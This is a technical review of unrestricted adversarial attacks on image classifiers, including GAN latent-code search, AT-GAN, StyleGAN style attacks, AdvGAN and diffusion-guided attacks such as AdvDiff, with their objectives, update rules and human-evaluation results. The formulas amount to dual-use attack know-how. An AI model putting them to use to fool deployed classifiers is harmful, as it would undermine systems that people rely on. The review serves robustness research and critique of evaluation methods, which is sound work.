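When f classifies an image generated with the label 3 as an 8, either f is wrong or the generator has produced an 8. L₀ does not distinguish between the two. If a change in the latent code turns the 3 into a clear 8, f will confidently classify it as an 8 and L₀ will fall to almost zero, just as it would in a successful attack.

Suppose the generator draws the wrong digit for 1% of codes and f misclassifies 1% of the correctly drawn digits. Among random codes, about half of the disagreements between the intended digit and f's label then come from generator errors, and that share grows as the classifier improves. L₁ and L₂ are meant to make the search avoid such cases, but Song and colleagues turned L₂ off on MNIST.

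They argue in an appendix that, under strong assumptions, the classifier is more likely to be at fault. The argument starts from a random matrix W with p inputs and q outputs, whose entries are independent of each other and no larger than K in size. Their Proposition 1 bounds how much the outputs can change, on average, when no input changes by more than ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/q) · max over ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖WΔ‖₁ ≤ 4εK · √(p(p log 2 + log(1/δ))/q) + εKp

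where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. The bound is smaller when there are few inputs and many outputs. A generator is like that, with perhaps 100 inputs and 784 outputs for an MNIST digit, while a ten-class classifier has 784 inputs and 10 outputs. For δ = 1%, the right-hand side comes to 112εK for the generator and 1,613εK for the classifier. Song and colleagues conclude that a small change to the code should disturb the generator less than the classifier, so that f is more likely to have caused a wrong answer.

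The proposition is true but adds nothing to simple arithmetic. Each output is a sum of p products, none larger than εK, so it can't change by more than εKp. This gives bounds of 100εK for the generator and 784εK for the classifier, which hold with certainty and without assuming independence. The proposition's bound is weaker because it adds a positive term to εKp. The number of outputs appears only in that term, so dropping it removes the supposed benefit of having many outputs and leaves only the fact that a generator has fewer inputs than a classifier.

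That is too little to support the conclusion. Both figures are upper limits, and a network with a lower limit can still change more in practice. The comparison also assumes the same K for both networks, although one produces pixels and the other produces scores. A small average change in the pixels can also turn one digit into another. Closing the two gaps that make a 3 different from an 8 might take 30 of the 784 pixels, which is an average change of about 0.04 if each goes from black to white.

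Song and colleagues extend their analysis from matrices to neural networks by replacing each network with its Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that describes how every output responds to a small change in every input. They assume that the Jacobian's entries are bounded and independent, and they say that they have not rigorously proved the relationship for non-linear functions.

Measurements of trained GANs suggest that the entries of a generator's Jacobian are unlikely to be independent. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) measured how fast the image changes along different latent directions in several well-known GANs, using a distance that approximates human judgements of similarity. In every model, a few directions accounted for most of the change. The eigenvalues, which give the squared rate of change along each direction, spanned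 five to ten orders of magnitude. For a 784-by-100 matrix of independent entries drawn from one distribution with mean zero, the largest eigenvalue would be only about 4.5 times the smallest. Odena, Buckman and colleagues (2018), in *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?*, also found that a generator's Jacobian usually begins to stretch some latent directions far more than others early in training.

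This matters for the attack as well as the proof, because gradient descent on the code favours the directions in which the image changes fastest. In the face models that Wang and Ponce examined, those directions altered attributes such as head angle, age and sex. Song and colleagues attacked the sex label on CelebA, so moving along such a direction could change the correct answer as well as the classifier's. An AC-GAN should be less prone to this because it receives the class separately and, according to Odena and colleagues, learns codes that do not depend on the class. Only people looking at the images can determine how well that separation holds for the codes the search finds.

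## Did the GAN attack fool robust classifiers with recognisable images?

The attack fooled robust classifiers with recognisable images of digits and faces. In 2018, Song and colleagues tried their latent search on two certified networks and three adversarially trained ones. For each network, it found images that the network misclassified, and for 84% to 91% of those images, most human judges saw the class the attacker had intended. These percentages measure how recognisable the images were more than how vulnerable the classifiers were.

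The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each image got five votes, and workers could choose "N/A". To check the procedure, Song and colleagues ran real MNIST digits through it, and the majority vote matched the true label 99.6% of the time. They limited the task to labelling digits and sorting faces by gender because they expected workers to find Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 harder to label.

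### Results against five networks

Both certified networks, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other by Kolter and Wong, classify MNIST digits and come with proofs of robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. The attack made 1,000 images of every digit against each network, counting any wrong label as a success and adding no pixel noise. Workers saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images made against the Raghunathan network and 88.8% of those made against the Kolter–Wong network.

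The digit 1 did far worse, at 48.3% and 57.3%, while the other nine digits averaged 91% and 92%. Song and colleagues give no reason for the gap. Perhaps, because a 1 is little more than one stroke, whatever makes a network read it as another digit often stops people from recognising it too.

The tests on adversarially trained networks were targeted and used 100 images for each pair of source and target classes, or 9,000 images for a dataset of ten digits. The table also gives the success rate of a standard perturbation attack on each network. For MNIST, this is the best published result at the time. For the other two datasets, it is the result of PGD with 20 steps and a maximum perturbation of 0.03.

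| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success of perturbation attack | Success of latent search | Latent search with pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The SVHN network was not very robust to begin with, since plain PGD already succeeded 59.9% of the time.

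### What the success rate measures

The 10.4% and 85.2% in the MNIST row have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable. The 10.4% is the share of a fixed set of test images on which a perturbation attack fools the network. The latent search starts again with a new code whenever it fails, so every image that reaches the judges has already fooled the network. The 85.2% is the share of those images that the judges accept as the intended digit.

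Song and colleagues do not report how many restarts their attack needed, so their experiments show that it can fool these networks but not how hard each one is to attack. Suppose that one starting code in two leads to a misclassified image for one network, and one in 200 for another. The second network is a hundred times harder to attack, but if people accept 850 of 1,000 finished images for each network, both success rates are 85%.

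Of the two certified networks, the Kolter–Wong network has by far the stronger guarantee, yet the attack has a higher success rate against it. The paper confusingly says that 88.8% of the samples fool this defence. That figure is actually the share that people recognise, and all of the samples fool the network.

*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) also attacked a Kolter–Wong network but measured success differently. An image counted as a success only if the network gave it the target label and human judges gave it the intended one, and the success rate was the share of all generated images that met both conditions. Failed attempts lower this rate, so it depends on the classifier as well as on the images.

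### Why the certificates still hold

For 94.2% of MNIST digits, the Kolter–Wong certificate proves that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can make the network misclassify the image, so such changes can succeed on at most 5.8%. For the Raghunathan network, the limit is 35.0%. These proofs normally don't cover a 3 generated from scratch, because it differs from every certified digit by more than 0.1 in at least one pixel. To refute a certificate, an attacker would need a misclassified image within 0.1 per pixel of a certified digit. Song and colleagues do not claim to have found one, and they say explicitly that the defence is not broken.

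A certificate also does not guarantee that the network is right about digits in general. The Kolter–Wong network classifies 98.2% of ordinary test digits correctly, so about 180 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits were already unrestricted adversarial examples before any attack. The latent search lets an attacker make more of them on demand, from a class of their choice.

One NeurIPS reviewer called the results against these defences "somewhat misleading", because the defences were designed for a different kind of attack, and asked Song and colleagues to state this more explicitly. This is a fair complaint about the presentation, but it does not change the finding. The reviewer also thought it more natural to train the defended networks on the generated images than on PGD images. The published paper does not include this experiment, so it does not show whether the weakness is easy to fix.

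### Transfer to other classifiers

Song and colleagues also took the images made against the Mądry network, kept those that the workers had accepted, and gave them to five other MNIST classifiers. The table shows how many each one classified correctly.

| Classifier | Ordinary digits | Images from latent search | Images with pixel noise up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry architecture, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
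| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan network, certified | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Kolter–Wong network, certified | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

Song and colleagues call this moderate transferability. Without pixel noise, that overstates the effect on the three uncertified networks, which still classified 93% to 95% of the images correctly. One of them has the same architecture as the target and differs only in its training. An attacker without access to the target would gain little from these images. But the result supports the human labels, since classifiers not used in the search mostly agreed with the workers about which digit each image showed.

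The certified networks did worse, losing 19 and 14 percentage points. This is hard to interpret because the paper does not report how well they classify AC-GAN digits that have not been through the search. Some of the loss may come from the images being generated rather than from the search.

The paper's introduction gives a bigger number, a 35.2% reduction in the accuracy of a certified classifier. This is the Kolter–Wong network's fall from 98.2% to 63.0%, and the attack needs the pixel noise to achieve it. That noise can change a pixel by 0.3, three times the change that the network's certificates cover, so the fall can't be attributed to the GAN alone.

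### Could people spot the generated digits?

An attacker could also try to beat a certified network by running PGD with a larger perturbation budget. Song and colleagues argued that the resulting images would look obviously altered, and tested this on people. They raised the budget of a 100-step PGD attack until it succeeded about as often as their GAN attack. PGD reached 86.0% against the Raghunathan network, at ε = 0.31, and 83.5% against the Kolter–Wong network, at ε = 0.2. Workers then saw an adversarial image next to an untouched MNIST digit and were asked which was synthetic, so guessing would be right half the time.

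| Network attacked | PGD images spotted | GAN images spotted |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Kolter–Wong | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The GAN images were harder to spot than the PGD images, but people still identified them correctly in 76.8% of pairs. If people guessed whenever they could not tell, they could tell in about 54% of pairs, compared with 86% for PGD.

The comparison also favours the GAN because PGD adds grey speckle to MNIST's pure black backgrounds, which is easy to notice but does not make the digits less recognisable. A reviewer pointed out that the PGD images looked like ordinary digits "with a fuzzed background" and suggested repeating the test on richer images, such as those in CIFAR-10. The same reviewer thought some of the GAN samples looked tampered with as well. Matching the two attacks by success rate does not make them equal either, because PGD's rate is the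 share of test digits that fool the network, while the GAN's is the share of fooling images that people accept.

Whether this test matters depends on the attacker. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) argues that generated images need not be photorealistic, because a classifier should correctly classify any image that unambiguously belongs to one class. By that standard, a digit that looks fake but is plainly a 3 is still a valid test image.

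### How firm are the labels?

All five workers chose the same label for only about 40% to 55% of the adversarial images, with CelebA at the top of that range. Most of the remaining images would not have counted under the unanimity rule of the bird-or-bicycle contest.

Some of the disagreement may be careless clicking. If each worker independently got 7% or 8% of digits wrong, the majority would still be right about 99.6% of the time, as it was on real MNIST digits, but all five would agree on only two thirds of the digits. That would leave a good part of the disagreement unexplained, probably because some of the pictures are unclear. Song and colleagues do not report how often the votes on real digits were unanimous, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from unclear pictures.

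They also leave out a second baseline, which is how often workers accept ordinary AC-GAN images made from random codes with no search. The search hardly damages the images if workers reject 10% of these ordinary ones anyway, but it spoils more than one in ten if they reject almost none. The 2020 study on feature perturbations measured this baseline for its own pre-trained generator. In a typical run, its five judges rejected about 53 of 192 untouched images, or 28%, for not matching the intended label.

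Two other features of the experiments limit how far the results generalise. The generator also trained on the test images, and for SVHN on 531,131 extra images, so the attacker had more training data than the classifiers did. The results don't show how well the attack would work with less. The experiments also used only small digits and aligned faces, which are among the easiest images for a GAN to generate.

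Better generators have since eased that last worry. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) attacked a classifier of scenes and objects with images from StyleGAN, a later and much more capable GAN. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 adversarial images, and the majority label matched the intended class for 99.2% of them. The study also included the missing control for realism. Workers took 74.7% of untouched StyleGAN images for real photographs, compared with 74.3% and 70.8% for its two kinds of adversarial image, so the attack itself lowered that rate by at most four percentage points.

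### Human judges and automatic scores

Asking people is slow and expensive, and much of the later literature doesn't do it. In their 2026 survey, Alotaibi and Ahmed list FID, LPIPS and SSIM as the usual measures of image naturalness, and find no single benchmark for attacks on image classifiers. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, using features extracted by a neural network. LPIPS and SSIM compare one image with another. None of the three measures whether an image matches its label. If a search turned every 3 into a perfect 8 and every 8 into a perfect 3, the set as a whole would look the same and its FID would not change, although none of the images would be adversarial examples.

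Collins, French and colleagues (2025) had a related problem in *NatADiff*. Their diffusion attack steers each picture towards a mixture of the true class and the wrong one. They count every misclassified image as a success, although a classifier that mislabels a ruined picture has not obviously made a mistake. Their highest average success rate, 73.2%, came from the run with the worst image quality by both of their automatic scores. They attribute this to visible artefacts, which they say "artificially inflate" the rate.

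An attack's success rate also depends on how specific the class labels are. ImageNet has separate classes for the great white shark and the tiger shark. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* that confusing the two is too easy to count as a successful attack. They grouped the classes into broader categories and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the broader category wrong. In one setting, this lowered their own attack's success rate from 62.0% to 47.9%.

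The automatic scores are also poor predictors of what people notice. *SCOOTER* had 346 participants rate photographs from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real". Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered by one of six attacks, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models. The study counted an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings of real and altered images differed by no more than 0.2, but the smallest difference was 1.1. A combined score from eight automatic metrics ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order to participants, with the recolouring attack that people found most obvious in first place.

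These participants judged whether someone had altered the picture, not what it showed. A lizard with a bright red patch is obviously altered but still recognisable as a lizard. *SCOOTER* therefore provides strong evidence against claims that such attacks go unnoticed, but little evidence about whether the altered images still match their original labels. The attacked classifier was also adversarially trained, which may have forced the attacks to make larger changes than usual.

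For text, human raters have directly tested whether an attack preserves meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports on an attack that swaps or deletes words until a misinformation detector changes its answer. The attack did well on automatic scores, but human raters found that only 7% of the sampled texts kept their original meaning, while 63% had changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of the sampled texts targeted an adversarially trained model, which made this a hard case, but an automatic similarity measure still failed to detect that about nine in ten texts had lost their original meaning.

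### Can another model do the judging?

A vision-language model, which takes an image and a question about it, could replace the human raters. *SCOOTER* gave its rating task to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which cost about $5 for a full set of images, compared with roughly £215 for a study with people. GPT-4o recognised 96% of real photographs as real and flagged 89% to 95% of the images from four of the attacks as modified. For the other two attacks, both based on diffusion models, it flagged 61% and 29%. People also found the attack with the 29% rate hardest to spot, but their average rating still put its images on the "modified" side, while GPT-4o's put them on the "real" side. In 2025, *SCOOTER* recommended GPT-4o only as a rough first screen, though newer models may do better.

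Hu and colleagues argue that images fooling the classifier can also fool a judge that is itself a neural network, such as the image-and-text model CLIP. The test would then reject as invalid any image that people label correctly but that misleads both networks, which would exclude the attacks that transfer best. Song and colleagues' auxiliary classifier has the same weakness.

Hu and colleagues propose instead that the attack produce two images at once, an adversarial one and a similar one that is not adversarial. The classifier must label the second image correctly, and a similarity measure such as LPIPS checks that the two look alike. If the classifier labels the second image correctly in 80 of 100 pairs, and the adversarial image fools it in 40 of those 80, the success rate is 50%. This reintroduces the shortcut of norm-bounded work, which gives an image the label of its neighbour, and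 the risk that a small change alters what the picture shows. They have to assume that the generator is not optimised to make such changes.

*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) uses the attacked classifier as a crude check on whether an image still shows what it was meant to show. The attack generates several candidates and sorts them by how highly the classifier ranks the target class. Among equally ranked candidates, its cautious setting keeps the one with the lowest confidence in that class, whereas an attack that simply maximises confidence would favour the highest. The reasoning is that an image has probably drifted from its intended content if the classifier is very sure about it.

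When an attack alters an existing image, people can compare the two versions. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) did this with exercise images altered to mislead AI systems that students might use to cheat. Annotators saw the clean and altered versions in random order, without knowing which was which, and said whether both contained the same answerable content. Excluding "unsure" answers, 97.8% of judgments were "same" (95% confidence interval 95.3% to 99.0%). In a separate check, each teacher saw only one version of a question and estimated how likely a given wrong answer was. Their estimates averaged 2.75 percentage points higher for altered images, a small but measurable shift. An image generated from a latent code has no clean version for comparison. The nearest equivalent is the image the generator produced from the starting code z⁰, before the search began.

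## How else have GANs been used to build such images?

Song and colleagues' latent search starts from a random code and has to run again for every image. Other GAN attacks start from a real picture, train the generator to produce misclassified images, or let the attacker choose which features change. AdvGAN also uses a GAN but limits the norm of the perturbation.

### Searching near a real input

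To find a misclassified image that resembles a particular picture, the attacker first needs that picture's latent code, which a standard GAN cannot supply. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a separate network to supply it, the inverter I. For images, training minimises

E‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + λ · E‖z − I(G(z))‖

The left-hand term is small when the generator can rebuild a real image x from the inverter's code. The right-hand term is small when the inverter recovers the code behind a generated image. The attack then looks for the nearest code that changes the classifier's answer:

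minimise over z: ‖z − I(x)‖, subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

The search works by trial and error. It draws 5,000 random codes close to I(x), runs the resulting images through the classifier and, if the prediction never changes, widens the radius by 0.01 and tries again. This needs only the classifier's predictions, so it works as a black-box attack, even on models without gradients. It is also slow, since reaching a distance of 1.61 takes about 160 rounds, or 800,000 queries for one image. A version that searches coarsely first and then narrows the range was about four times faster.

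That distance of 1.61 is the average for LeNet, an early neural network that classifies 98.71% of MNIST digits correctly. A random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees, classified 90.45% correctly and had an average distance of 1.24. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern across 80 classifiers and proposed using the distance to compare classifiers without labelled data.

The method's main weakness is that its search condition does not include the true label. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small changes preserve it. The better the classifier, the further the search has to go and the less safe that assumption becomes. Against a perfect classifier, the search would stop only when the picture showed something else, so the classifier would be right about every image the search returned. In photographs of churches and towers, some of the changes that switched the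 classifier's answer from "church" to "tower" turned a tree into a tower. In a small study, people thought that 71% of the images made against LeNet looked handwritten, but they were not asked which digit they saw.

Zhao and colleagues also attacked text, where an attacker cannot add faint noise because words are discrete. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to turn sentences into continuous codes that the attack could search. The target classifiers labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Given that a man in shorts is grilling, "The man is walking his dog" is a contradiction. Changing it to "The man is walking by the dog" made the weakest classifier label it as following from the first sentence. To fool the strongest classifier, which was 89.04% accurate, the attack had to change it to "A man is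 winning a race". People judged 58% of the sentences generated against this classifier to be similar to the originals, compared with 81% for a weaker classifier.

The search also found faults in Google Translate. A translation has no class to change, so Zhao and colleagues looked for English sentences with two verbs whose German translations kept only one. For example, the translation of "People sitting in a living room eating" left out "eating".

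### Training the generator to attack

AT-GAN moves the work from the search into training. Wang and colleagues first trained an ordinary generator, combining the class labels of an AC-GAN with a Wasserstein critic and gradient penalty. They then made a copy, G_attack, and trained it against a fixed classifier f to minimise

α · E[H(f(G_attack(z, y)), y_target)] + β · E‖G_original(z, y) + ρ − G_attack(z, y)‖₂

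H is the cross-entropy loss, ρ is limited random noise, and α and β are weights. The α term is small when f gives the target label. The β term keeps each image close to the one that the original generator makes from the same code. After training, a single pass turns any random code into an attack image. Making 1,000 MNIST images took 0.2 seconds, which is at least 750 times faster than Song's search. This time excludes training, which an attacker has to repeat for each new target.

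AT-GAN had a success rate of 91.4% against an MNIST network hardened with PGD, compared with 84.6% for Song's search and 5.9% for PGD. It beat Song's search on all twelve adversarially trained MNIST networks and on nine of the twelve for Fashion-MNIST. These rates are not comparable with those Song and colleagues published, which measured how often human judges accepted the images. To check whether images kept their intended labels, Wang and colleagues relied on sample pictures and a two-dimensional map that places similar images together. The attack images grouped by intended class on this map, which suggests that most kept their labels but does not show that any particular image did.

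Wang and colleagues call their images "non-constrained" to set them apart from Song's. By Song's definition, these images are unrestricted adversarial examples, provided that people see the intended class. The β term also ties each image to another image, pixel by pixel, and Wang and colleagues note that with a very large β the objective resembles that of a perturbation attack.

They offer a theorem to explain why the images should be as realistic and varied as real data. According to the theorem, as the distance in the β term shrinks to zero, so does the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the outputs of the two generators. But at zero distance the copy is no better at fooling f than the original. They also assume in the proof that images close together have similar probability densities, which does not follow. If a generator's images form a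 thin sheet in pixel space, a tiny sideways shift can produce a second sheet that shares no images with the first, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

The β term should also help AT-GAN preserve most of the original generator's variety, because it keeps each attack image near its own original. A generator trained only to fool f could turn every code into the same successful image, a form of the mode collapse that Bauer and Bindschaedler describe.

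### Changing styles and attributes

StyleGAN gives an attacker more say over what changes. It converts the latent code into style values for each layer of the generator and adds separate random noise for fine detail. In pictures of bedrooms, the layers that work at low resolution control the camera's viewpoint, the middle ones the furniture, and the last ones colours and materials. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, attacked classifiers by adjusting the styles s or the noise η:

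s ← s − ε · sign(∇ₛ J)

η ← η − δ · sign(∇_η J)

J is the classifier's loss for a wrong label, usually the one it rates least likely. On LSUN, a collection of scenes and objects, the attack took an average of 6.8 steps to fool the classifier when changing styles and 3.7 when changing noise. The attacker can also update only some layers, for example to change the colours but not the viewpoint. The loss has no term to keep the image in its true class. The attack relies instead on StyleGAN's realism and on stopping early. With ε = 0.004, ten steps move a style value by at most 0.04.

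For scenes and objects, human judges nearly always recognised the intended class, though style changes caused more failures (1.3%) than noise changes (0.3%). It is less certain that altered faces keep their original label. When Poursaeed and colleagues attacked a gender classifier, some men lost their beards and some women's faces became more masculine. Other researchers had warned that coarse changes might alter the label. The group's later paper, *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, rejects this, stating that such changes do not affect gender. Its human labels cover only scenes and objects, so they do not support that claim.

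Poursaeed and colleagues also tested a classifier protected by randomized smoothing. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% on noise-based attack images and 21.7% on style-based ones. The certificate still holds, as it did under Song's attack, although they describe these results as breaking a certified defence.

Other attacks edit named attributes, such as age or eyeglasses. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) used Fader Networks, which edit a photograph according to a number for each attribute. The attack keeps the original photograph fixed and uses gradients to adjust those numbers until a wrong label scores higher than the right one. The gender classifier it targeted was 99.7% accurate on ordinary test images. On 500 CelebA faces, the attack cut that accuracy to 52% when it could change only eyeglasses, 35% for age and 14% for nose shape. When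 it could change three attributes at once, accuracy fell to between 1% and 3%.

The attack did less well with AttGAN, a different editing network. Optimising five attributes left the classifier at 70.4% accuracy, while taking the worst of ten random settings left it at 32.8%, so the gradient search missed many errors that random sampling found easily. One of the five attributes was a moustache, and if the attack adds one to a woman's face and the classifier labels the face "male", it is hard to blame the classifier alone. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that attributes are hard to separate, and some of their edited faces had severe visible flaws.

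Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, set themselves a harder task. They attacked face-verification networks, which judge whether two photographs show the same person, and tried to make one person pass for another. The attack uses StarGAN, another editing network, to change an attribute such as hair colour, and then blends the original and edited versions inside the network:

F = β ⊙ F_original + (1 − β) ⊙ F_edited

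F is the output of an internal layer, and ⊙ means that every entry has its own blending weight. A term in the loss penalises weights that change abruptly across the image. When the attack adjusted only one number, which set how far to apply the edit, it succeeded 0.08% of the time. With a weight for every entry, it succeeded 100% of the time, at a threshold where the network wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a thousand. A new hair colour was almost never enough to fool the network. The attack succeeded mainly because of the fine pattern of blending, so it is less "semantic" than its name suggests.

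Qiu and colleagues chose 17 attributes that should not affect identity, mostly hair colours and facial expressions, which is safer than editing moustaches to fool a gender classifier. However, they asked people in their human study only which images looked reasonable, not whether the images still showed the same person. Images made against the researchers' own network transferred well, fooling the commercial service Face++ 67.7% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the best pixel attack they tried.

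### AdvGAN: a GAN with a norm limit

AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, does not generate a picture from scratch. Its generator takes a real image x and produces a perturbation G(x), which the attack adds to x. Training minimises

L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)]

L_adv is low when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen wrong label, and L_GAN is low when a discriminator cannot tell the altered images from real ones. The last term penalises perturbations with an ℓ2 norm above c. In the experiments, Xiao and colleagues also capped the ℓ∞ norm at 0.3 for MNIST and 8 on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10. These are the usual limits for PGD, so AdvGAN makes ordinary norm-bounded examples. Once trained, it makes 1,000 of them in less than a hundredth of a second.

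AdvGAN came first in a public black-box contest against the hardened MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. The "92.76% accuracy" reported in the AdvGAN paper is the share of digits that the network still classified correctly, so the attack caused errors on only 7.24%. Song's search found as many misclassified images as required against the same network. Both attacks used a GAN, but only AdvGAN had to keep its images within 0.3 of an existing digit. An attack can also be unrestricted without using a GAN, such as putting a sticker on a stop sign.

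### Which designs lasted

The table compares the designs once any generator or editing network is ready to use.

| Design | Cost per image | Variety | Control over changes | Risk of changing the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search near a real input | Up to hundreds of thousands of queries | Variations on the given input | Little beyond distance in latent space | High against accurate classifiers |
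| AT-GAN | One pass | Close to the original generator's | Class only | Limited by the pixel penalty, but without a check by human vote |
| StyleGAN | About 4 to 9 gradient steps | New picture from every code | Coarse or fine features, by layer | About 1% for scenes and objects, unsettled for gender |
| Attribute editing | A gradient search | Edits of a given photograph | Named attributes | Depends on the attribute and the task |
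| AdvGAN | One pass | One perturbation per image and target | Size of the perturbation | Low for small budgets |

For attackers with access to gradients, Joshi and colleagues replaced random sampling with gradient descent, which they argued scales better. The later StyleGAN paper describes finding a code for every real image as impractical for large datasets. It generates its training images from random codes instead, but keeps the layer-by-layer changes to style and noise.

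Later norm-bounded work kept AdvGAN's single-pass generation. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024) builds on it, although it criticises the original for producing examples that transfer poorly to other models. For unrestricted attacks, Zhao and colleagues suggested replacing the GAN with other generative models, and Joshi and colleagues expected their method to work with any new model that could edit attributes. Attackers have since turned to diffusion models.

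## How do diffusion models build such images?

Because a diffusion model removes noise in many small steps, an attacker can push the picture a little towards the wrong label at each one. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, developed this into a general attack. They preferred it to searching a GAN because Song's search uses gradients to alter the GAN's input codes, producing codes the GAN was not trained on. A code also has few numbers, so a small change can affect the whole picture. On ImageNet, they found that GAN attacks often produced distorted images or images that simply showed the target class.

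Diffusion models also cover more of the variety within a class than GANs do. Dai and colleagues compared BigGAN, a large GAN, with a diffusion model on ImageNet. BigGAN scored 0.95 and the diffusion model 0.94 on precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones. On recall, roughly the share of real images that resemble generated ones, BigGAN scored 0.21 and the diffusion model 0.73.

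Using many steps also helps. The ImageNet attack used 200, so each push could be small and later steps could repair some of the damage to the picture. These repairs can also undo the attack, so every method in this family has to balance repairing the picture against preserving the attack.

### Adding the classifier's gradient

At each step, the model draws a slightly cleaner image xₜ₋₁ from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σₜ. To make the picture show the intended class y, the network estimates the noise in xₜ twice, with and without the class label, and exaggerates the difference:

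n̂ = n̂(xₜ) + w · (n̂(xₜ, y) − n̂(xₜ))

This method is called classifier-free guidance, and the weight w sets how strongly the label influences the image. Text-to-image models use a written prompt instead of a label.

The attacker also wants the classifier f to output y_target. By Bayes' rule, the attacker should draw xₜ₋₁ with a probability proportional to

p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, y) · f(y_target | xₜ₋₁)

The logarithm of the normal distribution is −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ‖² / 2σₜ² plus a constant. Close to μ, the logarithm of the classifier's confidence is roughly a constant plus (xₜ₋₁ − μ) · g, where g is its gradient. Adding the two and completing the square gives

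−‖xₜ₋₁ − μ − σₜ²g‖² / 2σₜ² + constant

This is the same normal distribution with its mean moved by σₜ²g. The attack can therefore take an ordinary denoising step and then add the shift:

xₜ₋₁ ← xₜ₋₁ + s · σₜ² · ∇ log f(y_target | xₜ₋₁)

The guidance scale s sets the strength of the push. Dai and colleagues compute the gradient at the image just drawn instead of at μ, arguing that the two are close when the steps are small.

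The derivation assumes that f gives meaningful confidences for noisy images, but an ordinary classifier is trained only on clean ones. Dai and colleagues found that the push had little effect in the early, noisy steps. Later attacks replace the classifier's noisy input with the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean image.

AdvDiff can also adjust the starting noise between runs. If a finished image x₀ fails to fool f, the attack shifts that noise along the gradient computed at x₀ and generates the image again. The justification for this step is weaker, because it applies the same straight-line approximation between a finished image and almost pure noise, which are far apart. Dai and colleagues found that the push during denoising usually succeeded without much help from this step.

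In their main experiment, Dai and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, with s = 0.7 and up to five runs per image. The table compares AdvDiff with Song's search on BigGAN and with two other diffusion attacks. DiffAttack alters an existing image, and AdvDiffuser applies PGD steps to the partly denoised image. The AdvDiffuser figures come from Dai and colleagues' own implementation.

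| Attack | Success, ordinary network | Success, adversarially trained network | FID without and with attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song's search on BigGAN | 96.8% | 81.5% | 19.3 → 25.4 | 11.2 |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4% | 90.6% | 12.3 → 26.8 | 38.6 |
| DiffAttack | 92.8% | 88.4% | 12.3 → 20.5 | 28.2 |
| AdvDiff | 99.8% | 92.4% | 12.3 → 16.2 | 9.2 |

AdvDiff has the best score in every column. But the attack raised FID by about 31% for both BigGAN and AdvDiff, so by this measure the diffusion model did better only because its images were better before the attack. Dai and colleagues put more weight on the inception score, which fell by 48% for BigGAN and only 10% for AdvDiff. That score depends on the predictions of an Inception classifier, so images that also fool this classifier can lower the score without looking any worse.

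On MNIST, participants said GAN images showed the wrong digit in 42.5% of judgements, compared with 10.2% for AdvDiff images. The GAN rate was much higher than in Song's own study, where workers failed to see the intended digit in about 15% of images.

Dai and colleagues also trained a classifier on generated attack images, an experiment one of Song's reviewers had wanted to see. Training on 1,000 AdvDiff images per digit raised an MNIST network's accuracy under AdvDiff from 7.9% to about 32%, while training on PGD images raised it only to 13.5%. Against PGD, however, the network trained on AdvDiff images was only 16.8% accurate, compared with 79.2% for the PGD-trained one. On this evidence, training on generated images helps but falls far short of fixing the weakness.

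### What happens as the push gets stronger

Suppose the diffusion model gives one pixel a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the gradient there is 3. With s = 1, the attack moves the mean by 0.1² × 3 = 0.03, which is well within the model's normal variation. With s = 10, it moves the mean by 0.3, or three standard deviations, to a value the model would almost never sample without the attack. The straight-line approximation behind the formula is also least reliable that far from μ. Dai and colleagues got images with noisy textures at s = 10.

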